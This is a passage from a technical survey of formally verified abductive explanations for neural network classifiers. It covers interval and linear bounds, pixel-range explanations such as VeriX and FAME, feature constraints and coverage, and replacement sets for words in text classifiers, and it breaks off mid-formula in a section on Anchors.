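A check that takes less computation finds a range of possible values for each neuron but ignores which combinations of values can occur together. Gomes and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose inputs are $x_1$ in $[0, 0.7]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.2, 0.5]$. Its hidden neurons are $a = \max(x_1 + x_2, 0)$ and $b = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$, and its two class scores are $A = a + b$ and $B = a - b$. For the input $(0.7, 0.2)$, the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts class A.

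Now suppose $x_1$ is fixed at $0.7$ and $x_2$ is free. Then $a$ lies in $[0.9, 1.2]$ and $b$ in $[0.2, 0.5]$. Adding and subtracting the end points puts $A$ in $[1.1, 1.7]$ and $B$ in $[0.4, 1.0]$. The lowest possible $A$ is above the highest possible $B$, which proves without a solver that $x_1$ alone is sufficient.

If $x_1$ is 0.6 instead, the same calculation puts $A$ in $[0.9, 1.5]$ and $B$ in $[0.4, 1.0]$. The ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. But class A always wins, because $A = (0.6 + x_2) + (0.6 - x_2) = 1.2$ for every $x_2$ and $B$ never exceeds 1.0. The interval calculation gives a lower bound of 0.9 for $A$ because it adds the lowest values of $a$ and $b$, which cannot occur together: $a$ is lowest at $x_2 = 0.2$ and $b$ at $x_2 = 0.5$.

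This check is sound but incomplete, meaning its proofs are always correct but it cannot prove every true statement. Suppose the deletion algorithm uses only this check on the input $(0.6, 0.2)$. It keeps $x_2$ fixed because the check was inconclusive. It correctly keeps $x_1$ fixed, because the scores tie whenever $x_1$ is 0.2 or less. The result is the trivial explanation $\{1,2\}$, while the true AXp is $\{1\}$.

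The explanation is still sufficient, because the algorithm frees a feature only when it has proved that the remaining fixed features guarantee the prediction. But the explanation may not be minimal, because a feature may stay fixed only because the algorithm didn't find a proof. A reader therefore can't conclude that every feature in it was needed.

Gomes and colleagues avoid the loss by calling the MILP solver whenever the intervals are inconclusive. The intervals also simplify the solver's problem. If they show that a neuron's sum is always positive, its output equals the sum, and if the sum is never positive, its output is zero, so in both cases the neuron needs no on/off variable. The method returns the same explanations as the 2019 method, and it removed more than half of the on/off variables on the handwritten-digit networks.

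The time saved depends on the size of the network. For a network with six layers of 12 neurons, the method cut the time needed to explain predictions on 180 low-resolution digits by 89%, from 3,505 seconds to 376. But it was slower on 8 of the 14 networks, mostly the smaller ones. On the largest MNIST network, solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, though the total was still 2,513 seconds. Nearly all of that was spent on work outside the solver, such as computing the bounds and rewriting the constraints, so a better implementation might save more time than a better solver.

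Queiroz and colleagues narrow the ranges by splitting a feature's range in half and checking each half separately. A set is sufficient if and only if it passes on both halves, so a counterexample in one makes checking the other unnecessary. In their example, a neuron computes $-x_1 + 2x_2$, with $x_1$ in $[0.2, 0.7]$ and $x_2$ in $[0.2, 0.5]$, so its sum can be positive or negative. On the half where $x_2$ is at least 0.35, the sum is never negative, so the neuron no longer needs an on/off variable.

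Slicing each additional feature doubles the number of pieces, so they sliced at most three features, chosen at random. On networks with four hidden layers, slicing three features cut the time by 40% on one heart-disease table and by 37% on the Australian table. Slicing always increased the time on another table, and it never helped networks with two hidden layers. It seems to save time when it removes many on/off variables. How many it removes depends on the data and probably on which features are sliced.

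### Images and a narrow range around each pixel

These refinements keep the original guarantee, in which a free feature may take any value. For images, most later work gave that up. A free pixel may move only a small distance $\epsilon$ from its observed brightness, and a set $X$ is sufficient if

$$\forall x: \ \Big[\max_i |x_i - v_i| \le \epsilon \ \land \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

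Researchers call a minimal set of this kind a distance-restricted explanation.

One reason for the change is that suitable tools already existed. A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a forbidden outcome, and tries either to prove that no allowed input leads to that outcome or to find one that does. The property researchers have studied most is adversarial robustness, which is whether a small change to every pixel can alter the class. Checking distance-restricted sufficiency is the same problem with some pixels fixed. Narrow input ranges also give tighter bounds, so an incomplete verifier succeeds more often.

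Limiting how much each pixel can change weakens the guarantee. Bassan and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.01$ for MNIST, which on the usual scale from 0 to 1 is about two and a half of 255 grey levels, so their explanations don't cover a digit with a visible smudge on a free pixel. The size of the explanation also depends strongly on $\epsilon$. In their tests, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 to 219 of 784 pixels and roughly doubled the time per image. If the range is so narrow that no allowed change alters the class, the only AXp is the empty set, so a short explanation may only reflect a small $\epsilon$.

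VeriX, a program that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the deletion algorithm on these narrower questions. It starts by freeing the pixels to which the network is least sensitive, since their checks are most likely to pass. When Bassan and colleagues tested this order with their own method, the explanations averaged 153 pixels, compared with 231 when the program went through the image in sequence.

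VeriX+, the 2024 successor to VeriX, uses binary search to reduce the number of checks. It tries to free half of the remaining pixels at once, and splits the group only if the check fails. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriX+ as the best earlier method, but points out two weaknesses. VeriX+ relies on Marabou, an exact verifier that does not scale to large networks, and it still needs a good order for testing the pixels. Choosing that order depends on knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is meant to show.

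### Checking a smaller network first

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each check needs by running it on a reduced network. They merge neurons that behave alike over the allowed inputs and track the resulting error, so the reduced network returns a range for each class score that always contains the true score. If the predicted class scores highest on the reduced network even in the worst case, it also scores highest on the original, and the pixel can be left out of the explanation.

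If the check fails, the program extracts a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the class changes, the pixel must stay fixed. Otherwise the failure may come from the merging, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. In the experiments it started with 10% of the neurons and added 10% at each step, up to the full network.

A toy example in the paper has three inputs and three hidden neurons. With only the third input fixed, the predicted class's score on the fully merged network ranges from 17 to 59, and its rival's from 4 to 28. The ranges overlap, so the check fails. After the program restores one neuron, the ranges narrow to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, and the check passes.

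The method cut the average time per image by 41% on MNIST, from 208 to 122 seconds, for a network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. It cut the time by 36% on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, and by 56% on GTSRB, which contains images of German traffic signs. Each GTSRB explanation still took almost three hours.

With a 100-second limit on MNIST, the explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method, which checked fewer pixels in that time. Keeping the network at 10% of its neurons produced explanations of 507 pixels because its ranges were too wide to free more pixels, while keeping it at 90% produced explanations of 373 pixels because each check was too slow.

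Bassan and colleagues prove that their method produces a minimal explanation, but the proof assumes that the check on the full network is exact. Verifiers can check ReLU networks exactly. The MNIST and GTSRB networks use the sigmoid, a smooth function for which verifiers usually rely on bounds, so those explanations may be minimal only in the sense that the verifier could not prove any remaining feature unnecessary.

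Anchors was much faster on the same images, taking about half a second per digit. SIS, a similar sampling method, took 323 seconds per digit, which was slower than both ways of computing a proof, though it was faster than both on the other two datasets. But on each of the three datasets, at most a quarter of the explanations from Anchors or SIS were sufficient.

### Freeing pixels in batches

Testing pixels separately and then freeing all those that passed would be much faster, but unsound. In the loan example, either gender or property can be freed if the other stays fixed, but freeing both loses the guarantee.

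FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, instead uses linear bounds to decide which pixels can go free together. Let $f_c$ be the score of the predicted class and $f_i$ the score of a rival. A verifier computes weights $W^i$ and a constant $w^i$ such that

$$f_i(x') - f_c(x') \le W^i \cdot x' + w^i$$

for every allowed input $x'$. As long as the right-hand side stays at or below zero, class $i$ cannot overtake the predicted class.

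The network now has a linear stand-in, and the budget calculation for linear models applies again. Let $b^i$ be the value of the bound at the observed image, and let $c_{ij}$ be the most by which moving pixel $j$ within its range can raise it. A set $A$ of pixels can go free together if, for every rival class $i$,

$$\sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le -b^i.$$

With only one rival class, it is optimal to take the pixels that use the least of the budget first. With several, each pixel uses part of several budgets, and finding the largest set of pixels that fits within them all is an NP-hard packing problem. As a shortcut, FAME calculates the largest share of any one budget that each pixel would use, and takes the pixel for which this share is smallest. In a single round, the resulting explanations had on average fewer than nine more features than the optimal ones, and the calculation was about ten times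 faster.

Bounds that allow every pixel to change are often too loose to free any of them. FAME therefore computes bounds for inputs in which at most $m$ pixels change, besides those already freed, and then frees at most $m$ more. The proof remains valid because changing only those pixels can't produce any of the inputs this limit excludes. After each batch, FAME recomputes the bounds and tries to free more pixels. It then tests the remaining pixels one at a time. An exact pass with VeriX+ can then free pixels that the bounds could not.

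| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

The table gives the average size of an explanation and the average time to compute it. FAME alone found smaller explanations than VeriX+ on three of the four networks, even though only VeriX+ guarantees minimality. This is possible because a minimal explanation is not always the smallest one. The exact pass removed less than one feature on average for three of the networks and about nine for the other, so the incomplete check seems to have left in few unnecessary features. But these networks are small. The fully connected ones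 have two hidden layers of ten neurons each, far fewer neurons than the MNIST network that Bassan and colleagues explained.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. The network classifies CIFAR-10 photographs of 1,024 pixels. It has five convolutional and two fully connected layers but no attention layers, which are harder to bound. Each free pixel could change by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. One round of FAME freed between five and six pixels on average. Repeated rounds with recomputed bounds freed 476, taking about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor.

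The average reported for the complete procedure is lower, at 241 free pixels. Later steps can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably cover different sets of images. In both cases, more than half of each photograph stayed fixed on average. The fixed pixels provably guarantee the class within that narrow range, but nobody knows how many of them are unnecessary, because no exact method can finish.

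## What the definition assumes about features

The guarantee of an abductive explanation covers only inputs in the feature space. Defining that space as a product of feature domains assumes four things: the number of features is fixed, each feature means the same thing in every input, each feature has a known range, and every combination of values is a possible input. A fifth assumption is that a person can understand each feature, since otherwise a list of features explains little. A loan application meets these assumptions fairly well, an image meets some of them, and a film review meets none of them well.

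### Length and position

Every row of the bank's table has the same columns. Photographs vary in size, but a program can rescale them to a fixed grid, and a smaller picture of a traffic sign still shows the sign. There is no similar mechanical way to shorten a seven-word sentence to five words.

The toy review classifier adds the first coordinates of the word vectors, which are −2 for "dull", 1 for "moving", 3 for "masterpiece" and 0 for the other words used here. It classifies "a dull but moving film" as negative, with a sum of −1, and "a dull but moving film, a masterpiece" as positive, with a sum of 2. The trivial explanation of the first decision fixes all five words, so it always holds over five-word texts. The longer review starts with the same five words but is classified as positive. The proof is still correct because the longer review is outside the feature space. Padding can give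 both reviews the same length, but designers must then decide what the filler positions may hold.

A word added at the front shifts every position.

| Position | Original review | With "honestly" in front |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | honestly |
| 2 | dull | a |
| 3 | but | dull |
| 4 | moving | but |
| 5 | film | moving |
| 6 | | film |

A proof that "dull" in position 2 guarantees "negative" doesn't apply to the longer text, where position 2 holds "a", even though the toy classifier ignores word order and the sum is −1 for both texts. A reader who sees "dull" highlighted will probably think the review was classified as negative because it contains the word "dull", which is a claim about far more texts than the proof covers.

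The property column of the loan table always records property. A pixel's number always refers to the same place in the frame, but not to the same part of the object. If a handwritten 1 moves three pixels to the right, its stroke lies on different features. MNIST reduces this problem by centring the digits. In a text, neighbouring words can also change what a fixed word means. If position 1 is free, the feature space includes "never dull but moving film", in which "dull" is part of the praise.

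### The range of a feature

A yes/no column has two possible values and a greyscale pixel has 256, so a proof can cover every value. Income has no natural maximum, so someone has to choose one, and the proof does not cover applicants who earn more. Another option is to replace the numbers with bands, as *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* does with four to six intervals per numeric column. An explanation then names a band of incomes.

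Writers can use words outside a language model's vocabulary, so the vocabulary doesn't cover the full range of values a word feature can take. For example, "duull" in "a duull but moving film" is in no dictionary, and depending on the model it becomes several tokens or a single marker for unknown words.

Allowing any vocabulary word in a free position is also too permissive. In the toy review, replacing any one of the five words with "masterpiece" raises the sum above zero, so no position can be left free and the only AXp is the trivial one, which contains all five words. Suppose instead that a free position could hold only its original word or words whose first coordinate is at most 0.3. Then "dull" would be enough by itself, since the sum could not exceed $-2 + 1 + 3 \times 0.3 = -0.1$. The explanation can therefore have one word or five, depending on the replacement set, which is the list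 of words allowed in a free position.

### Combinations that cannot occur

All sixteen rows of Alice's loan table describe people who could exist, but larger tables usually contain impossible rows, such as a pregnant man or a date in both March and June. Most possible grids of pixels are noise. With "dull" and "film" fixed, the space of five-word texts includes "but dull but but film", and a proof has to cover that text too.

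Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat the classifier as a partial function, which has no value on inputs that break a known constraint. Write $C(x)$ for "$x$ satisfies the constraint". A set $X$ is then sufficient if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \ \Big[C(x) \land \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c,$$

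and minimality works as before. The only change is that impossible inputs no longer count as counterexamples.

Suppose the bank with the three-feature rule $x_1 \land (x_2 \lor x_3)$ (the applicant has a job and is male or owns property) serves a mining town whose only employer hires only men. Then $x_1 = 1$ implies $x_2 = 1$, so $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ are impossible. Without this constraint, the AXps for the man with a job and a flat are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. With it, the only possible applicants with a job are $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$, and the bank accepts both, so $\{1\}$ is sufficient and is the only AXp. The set $\{1\}$ is still a CXp, but $\{2,3\}$ no longer is, because it depended on $(1,0,0)$, a woman with a job and no property.

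A program needs no new algorithm for this. Gorji and Rubin prove that the explanations are exactly those of an ordinary classifier defined by "if the constraint holds, the class is $c$", which assigns every impossible input to the class being explained. In the mining town this formula simplifies to $x_1$:

$$(x_1 \rightarrow x_2) \rightarrow \big(x_1 \land (x_2 \lor x_3)\big) \ \equiv \ x_1.$$

Another encoding, which may seem more natural, counts impossible applicants as rejected. This replaces the outer arrow with "and", so the formula becomes $x_1 \land x_2$ and the man's gender returns to his explanation. Gorji and Rubin show that this encoding never gives more concise explanations than the first and can give much longer ones.

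Gorji and Rubin also prove that every AXp computed without the constraint contains one computed with it, so adding the constraint never makes the shortest explanation longer. One of their tests used a decision tree trained on clinical records to predict recovery from head injury. The table had one yes/no column for each age band, each pupil response and so on, and the constraint was that exactly one column in each group is "yes". For one patient, the path through the tree had five conditions. The AXp that ignored the constraint had four: two about motor response and pupils, and two stating that the patient was not in age band 6 or 7. Adding the constraint produced a three-condition AXp that replaced the two age conditions with "in age band 1". The four-condition AXp remained valid and, though longer, applies to more patients. Gorji and Rubin see no reason to prefer either without a further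 assumption about what users want.

Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. Another tree predicted whether X had won a game of tic-tac-toe. For a board with three Xs in the top row and Os in two bottom corners, Gorji and Rubin found 8 AXps without constraints, 11 when no square could hold both an X and an O, and 46 when the board had to result from legal alternating moves. One of the 46 consists of three blank squares and a fourth that holds an O. In a legal game, these four squares are enough to imply that X has won, even though they include none of the Xs in the top row.

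### Redundant explanations and coverage

Shrinking the feature space therefore creates a new problem, which Cooper and Amgoud (2024) set out to fix in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*. Their example is a classifier that returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant, in a feature space where only women can be pregnant. The decision for a pregnant woman has two AXps, "woman" and "pregnant". The second is redundant because the first already covers every pregnant person in the space.

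In the mining town, the bank rejects a woman with no job and no property, $(0,0,0)$. "No job" is an AXp for this decision, and so is "woman", because a woman in this town cannot have a job. "Woman" would still be an AXp if the bank ignored gender and lent to everyone with a job. Cooper and Amgoud call such an explanation superfluous. It is logically correct, but it reflects a dependency between features rather than how the classifier uses them.

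There can be very many such explanations. Suppose a classifier returns the value of its last feature, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. With 21 binary features, all equal to 1, the natural explanation is the last feature. But any ten of the other twenty also force it to be 1, which adds 184,756 explanations, none of which includes the only feature the classifier uses.

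Their remedy compares sets of feature values by their coverage, meaning the possible inputs that have those values. A sufficient set is a coverage-based explanation if no other sufficient set covers all the same inputs and more. In the mining town, "no job" covers four possible applicants and "woman" covers two of those four, so only "no job" remains. In the 21-feature example, only the last feature remains. Different sets can have identical coverage, so the strictest version also requires subset-minimality and keeps only one set from each group with the same coverage.

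This settles Gorji and Rubin's open question in favour of generality. For the patient with the head injury, the coverage rule would keep the four-condition explanation and discard the shorter one, which people who value short explanations may not consider an improvement.

Coverage also makes the computation harder. To confirm a coverage-based explanation, a program has to rule out every rival that covers more, and checking whether a single rival is sufficient is already a coNP problem. Cooper and Amgoud prove that confirming such an explanation is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, the complement of $\Sigma_2^P$, the class for which finding a smallest explanation is hard. With $n$ features, finding one coverage-based explanation takes up to $n$ of these confirmation tests.

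They therefore also define versions that check only a recorded sample. With $m$ recorded inputs, an AXp takes time proportional to at most $mn^2$ and a coverage-based explanation at most $m^2n^2$, whatever the classifier. But explanations checked only on a sample can conflict, which violates a property they call coherence. From a sample of animals, a program might explain that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and that an eagle is not one because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations imply different classes for it. Explanations proved over all possible inputs cannot conflict like this. For text, a sample would be a particularly weak substitute for all possible inputs. If only one review in the sample has "dull" as its second word, that word in that position is sufficient for the review's class, whatever that class is.

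### The dispute over unrealistic inputs

Researchers who favour constraints argue that proofs covering impossible inputs make AXps too long and CXps misleading. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* gives an example of a misleading CXp, using rules that predict income. The rules predict "under 50,000" for a separated man whose relationship is listed as "not in family". One CXp contains only his marital status, because the rules predict a high income for anyone married. But changing only his marital status would produce a married man listed as "not in family", a combination that an assumed constraint excludes. With the constraint, the CXp must also include his relationship.

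The paper also measures how much this matters. Its program searches a dataset for if-then rules without exceptions, such as "if the relationship is 'husband', the status is 'married'", and uses them as constraints. The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values.

| Dataset | AXp without rules | AXp with rules | CXp without rules | CXp with rules |
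|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| compas | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| lending | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| recidivism | 7.01 | 4.01 | 1.42 | 1.82 |

The effect varied a lot. For boosted trees on the lending data, the smallest AXp shrank only from 1.99 features to 1.80, while for one instance on a binarised network it fell from 17 to 2. For boosted trees, the rules also raised the share of heuristic explanations that were correct, from 14% to 73% for Anchors and from 73% to 94% for SHAP. Most of the errors that formal checks find in Anchors explanations of these models therefore involve inputs that the rules exclude.

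A classifier may still meet inputs that the constraints rule out. People mistype forms or lie on them, attackers choose inputs that nobody expected, and the world changes. If the mine hires its first woman and she owns no property, the bank will reject her, and "has a job" will no longer guarantee a loan. Until then, the constrained explanation of the man's loan leaves out his gender, even though the bank's rule discriminates by gender. An auditor would therefore want the proof over the full feature space. Even a pregnant man, Cooper and Amgoud's stock example of an impossible input, can be a real patient, since a trans man's record may list him as male.

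Rules taken from data are especially open to this reply. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, an unrestricted search found about 2,100 rules per dataset on average, and the average rule held for 99.08% of unseen rows. In a dataset with those figures, a new row would break about 19 rules on average, though a few unusual rows might account for most of the violations. The married man outside a family could be living apart from his wife.

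How to treat a constraint should depend on its source. When software fills in the age-band columns, it can ensure that exactly one of them is "yes", so proofs can safely ignore the other combinations. A pattern in past data isn't guaranteed to hold, so it is better to attach the rules to the explanation as conditions. The paper's program can do this by removing the rules one at a time, checking whether the explanation is still sufficient, and reporting the rules it needs. The result has the form "these three features guarantee the class, provided that these two rules hold", which a reader can dispute.

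Natural language has few safe constraints. No known formula is true of exactly the sentences people write, which include fragments, misspellings and strings of keywords. A reader who wants to know about ordinary reviews doesn't need a proof to cover "but dull but but film", though someone trying to fool a spam filter may well send a text like that.

### Pixels, blocks and words

Most table columns mean something to the person who filled in the form, but individual pixels don't. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) points out that someone looking at a single pixel can't tell where in the image it came from or what it depicts. A reader may therefore learn very little from an AXp of 200 scattered pixels, even if it is provably sufficient.

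The usual solution is to group neighbouring pixels into blocks, called superpixels, often by a shared property such as colour, and to treat each block as one feature. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025), which offers a statistical guarantee rather than a proof, uses superpixels because sets chosen pixel by pixel can be highly fragmented. *Beyond L_2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that applied the idea to AXps and produced explanations that were larger but easier to interpret. Later work combined these blocks with VeriX's narrow range around each pixel's value.

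Grouping pixels into blocks makes explanations cover more of the image, because a block stays fixed if any pixel in it is needed. A 7-by-7 grid divides an MNIST image into 49 blocks of 16 pixels, so the deletion algorithm runs 49 checks instead of 784. But if a pixel-level AXp has 20 pixels, each in a different block, fixing those blocks fixes 320 pixels, or 41% of the image. The explanation is still sufficient, though it is minimal only in that no whole block can be freed.

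Grouping can also hide a distinction that someone wanted to see. Suppose a program treats gender and property as one block in the original three-feature bank example, without the mining-town constraint. For the man with a job and a flat, freeing the block allows $(1,0,0)$, which the bank rejects, so both features must stay fixed, and so must the job. The only explanation is then the trivial one, which contains all three features and doesn't show that his gender is unnecessary once property is fixed.

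The choice of blocks also affects which explanations a search finds. According to *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), a fixed 7-by-7 grid greatly reduces the computation but may miss some explanations. The paper's method is an approximate search with no formal guarantees. It starts with large random blocks, refines them, and repeats the process from different starting points.

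Text has an advantage here because people can read words, though they can't always read the model's tokens. Suppose a model splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", and a program treats each token as a feature. An explanation that fixed only "un" and "able" would also have to hold for "unbeatable", which few readers would guess from two highlighted fragments. Treating the word as one block avoids this, just as it makes sense to treat all the coordinates of a word's vector as one block. But the block then has to allow replacements of different lengths. If "dull" is a single token, replacing "unwatchable" with it shortens the input by two tokens and moves every later word two positions earlier.

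## When features are words: what may replace a free word

A proof about a text has to specify what may fill the positions the explanation leaves free. Researchers have used four options: any word in the vocabulary, a word from a list of substitutes, a mask that marks a missing word, and a word drawn at random or by a language model.

Take a text $w = (w_1, \dots, w_l)$ with class $c$, and let $R_i$ be the replacement set for position $i$. A set $X$ of positions is sufficient if

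$$\forall u: \ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in X} (u_i = w_i) \ \land \bigwedge_{i \notin X} (u_i \in R_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(u) = c.$$

The first three answers are choices of $R_i$, and the fourth replaces "for all" with a probability. All four keep the number of positions the same, so none covers deleting a word to make the text shorter. They also replace a free word with actual words or markers, whereas some methods let the word's vector move through a continuous region.

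### Any word in the vocabulary

Suppose a classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and returns "positive" if the sum exceeds 0. This is a linear bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. In "truly good film" the weights are 0.5, 2 and 0, so the sum is 2.5. The lowest weight in the vocabulary is −3, for "unwatchable". The table shows the lowest sum you can get by replacing the free words, first when any word in the vocabulary is allowed and then when each replacement must come from that word's short list of substitutes. The lowest weights on those lists are −0.2 for "truly", 0.2 for "good" and −0.1 for "film".

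| Fixed words | Lowest sum, any word | Lowest sum, listed substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| none | −9.0 | −0.1 |
| truly | −5.5 | 0.6 |
| good | −4.0 | 1.7 |
| film | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| truly, good | −0.5 | 2.4 |
| truly, film | −2.5 | 0.7 |
| good, film | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| all three | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If any word in the vocabulary may replace a free word, only the whole sentence is sufficient. Even with "truly" and "good" fixed, replacing "film" with "unwatchable" makes the classification negative. This trivial explanation is correct, but it tells a reader only that no two of the three words can outweigh the worst word in the vocabulary. In a longer review, "film" could be left free if the weights of the other words added up to more than 3.

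With a vocabulary of $V$ words and $k$ free positions, an explanation must cover $V^k$ texts. For 30,000 words and two free positions, that is 900 million texts. With the same vocabulary, a 200-word review with ten words fixed has $30{,}000^{190}$ alternatives, a number with 851 digits.

The linear model escapes this explosion because the worst word for one position is the same whatever the other positions hold. Writing $a(u)$ for the weight of word $u$, a set $X$ is sufficient for "positive" exactly when

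$$\sum_{i \in X} a(w_i) + \sum_{i \notin X} \min_{u \in R_i} a(u) > 0.$$

If a classifier adds up word weights, a program can find the lowest weight once and add it for each free position. In a network that responds to word order and combinations, the worst word in one position can depend on its neighbours. For example, "not" lowers a positive-sentiment score before "good" but raises it before "bad". A verifier therefore has to reason about the positions jointly instead of minimising over each one separately.

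### A list of substitutes

Lists of substitutes come from research on attacks that reword a text to fool a classifier. *SAFER* (2020) gives each word $x$ a set $S_x$ of $x$ and its synonyms. The relation is symmetric, so "film" and "movie" can replace each other. An attacker may swap up to a given number of words, and the classifier is certified robust on a text if it classifies every permitted rewording correctly.

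With the lists for "truly good film", there are two AXps, {good} and {truly}. Fixing "film" alone fails because the sum can fall to 0, and it must exceed 0. If we delete the weakest substitutes for "good", the lowest weight on that list rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The lowest sum with every word free is then $-0.2 + 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.2$, so the empty set is sufficient. For a correctly classified text, an empty explanation over synonym lists amounts to certified robustness to any number of swaps from those lists.

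An explanation of this kind therefore depends on the chosen synonym lists, so a reader needs to see them along with the highlighted words. "Truly" is an AXp here only because the permitted substitutes for "good" are all at least slightly positive, which a reader who saw only the highlighted word would be unlikely to guess. The more consistently a classifier treats synonyms, the less there is to highlight, even though changing "good" to "bad" might reverse the decision. Synonym lists show where the choice of wording matters, but they would have to include words with other meanings to show which meanings the class depends on.

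Even with short lists of replacements, there are too many combinations to check one by one. With five options per word, the 200-word review with ten words fixed still has $5^{190}$ versions, a number with 133 digits. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) covers all combinations of substitutions such as "better" for "best" and "movies" for "films", using interval bounds like those used for images. It derives these bounds for LSTMs, which read a text word by word, and for attention layers. If the upper bound on the worst-case error is low enough, the class holds for every combination. If not, the result is inconclusive, as it is for images.

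### A mask in place of the word

Replacing every free word with a mask leaves exactly one text to check. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call a set of fixed words that passes this test a baseline sufficient reason. The mask is a natural choice for BERT because BERT was originally trained partly to guess masked words.

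If the mask has weight 0 in the linear example, {good} gives a sum of 2 and {truly} gives 0.5, so each is sufficient. Running the classifier once on each masked text proves this, but only for that text and not for texts a reviewer might write, such as "truly bad film".

Masking also breaks the monotonicity that the deletion algorithm relies on. The earlier toy classifier gave "a dull but moving film" a sum of −1, with −2 from "dull" and 1 from "moving". It returns "negative" for any sum of 0 or less. With every word masked, the sum is 0, so the empty set is sufficient. If only "moving" is left unmasked, the sum is 1, so the larger set {moving} is not sufficient. A left-to-right deletion pass keeps "dull", because masking it while "moving" is still visible changes the class. The pass then masks "moving" but does not retest "dull", so it returns {dull} even though the empty set is sufficient.

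Monotonicity returns if each free word can either stay or become a mask. With $k$ free words, there are then $2^k$ texts to cover instead of one, and {dull} is the only AXp. This version seems closer to what a reader wants, since the empty set was sufficient before only because the toy classifier calls a blank text negative.

Finding a smallest set remains hard even when each check takes a single run of the classifier. Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with a fixed baseline such as a mask.

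### Training a network to pick its own words

Because of this difficulty, Bassan and colleagues train the classifier to produce the explanation itself, a method they call sufficient subset training. The network has two outputs, the usual class scores and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features whose number reaches 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the program masks the other features, runs the network a second time and adds up three penalties:

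- one for predicting the wrong class;
- one for a masked text whose prediction differs from the first prediction;
- one for the size of the explanation.

The second run also trains the network on masked texts. An ordinary classifier may never have been trained on such texts, so its response to them can be a poor guide to which words mattered.

They tested this with BERT on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first. The table shows the average share of the input included in an explanation, and the share of test cases in which the class stayed the same after everything outside the explanation was masked.

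| Method | IMDB: input kept | IMDB: class unchanged | SNLI: input kept | SNLI: class unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.12% | 39.6% | 10% | 40.24% |
| SIS | 22.57% | 97.89% | 12.74% | 49.29% |
| Subset training | 28.96% | 98.05% | 39% | 95.88% |

The trained network took about a millisecond per explanation, compared with 22 seconds for Anchors and 15 for SIS on IMDB. Anchors also hit a ten-minute limit on a fifth of the reviews. Subset training lowered accuracy by 0.89% on IMDB and 0.32% on SNLI. On IMDB, its main advantage over SIS was speed, since SIS explanations were almost as reliable and used fewer words. The comparison is uneven because Anchors and SIS were applied to ordinary classifiers, while the subset-trained networks had learned to handle masked inputs.

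A second version replaced the free words with random ones during training. The class then stayed the same in 95.67% of IMDB cases and 95.35% of SNLI cases, and accuracy fell by 0.87% and 0.61%. The explanations grew to 49.7% and 53.69% of the input. Bassan and colleagues attribute the growth to random words, which, unlike masks, can push a review towards the opposite class. In their MNIST tests, however, explanations settled at 50% of the pixels when the size penalty was close to zero, because the random starting weights select about half the features and training barely changes the selection. The sizes near 50% on text could partly reflect the same effect, although the example they print keeps phrases such as "really hard".

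When a trained network picks the subset of words, there is no proof that the subset is enough to keep the classifier's prediction. Training lowers the average penalty over many texts, and the masked text got a different class for about 2% of the IMDB reviews and 4% of the SNLI pairs. If the free words are masked, running the classifier once more on the masked text shows whether a particular subset works. That run doesn't show whether the subset is minimal, and if the free words are replaced at random, it tests only one of the possible replacements.

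### Random replacement and the precision of an anchor

Anchors is the best-known method of this kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain why a sentiment classifier calls "This movie is not bad" positive with the rule {not, bad}. To test a rule $A$, they draw altered texts $z$ that keep its words and replace others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar vectors. The precision of the rule is the share of such texts that keep the original class:

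$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[\kappa(z) = \kappa(w)\big].$$

Its coverage is the probability that an altered text drawn without fixing anything meets the rule. Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

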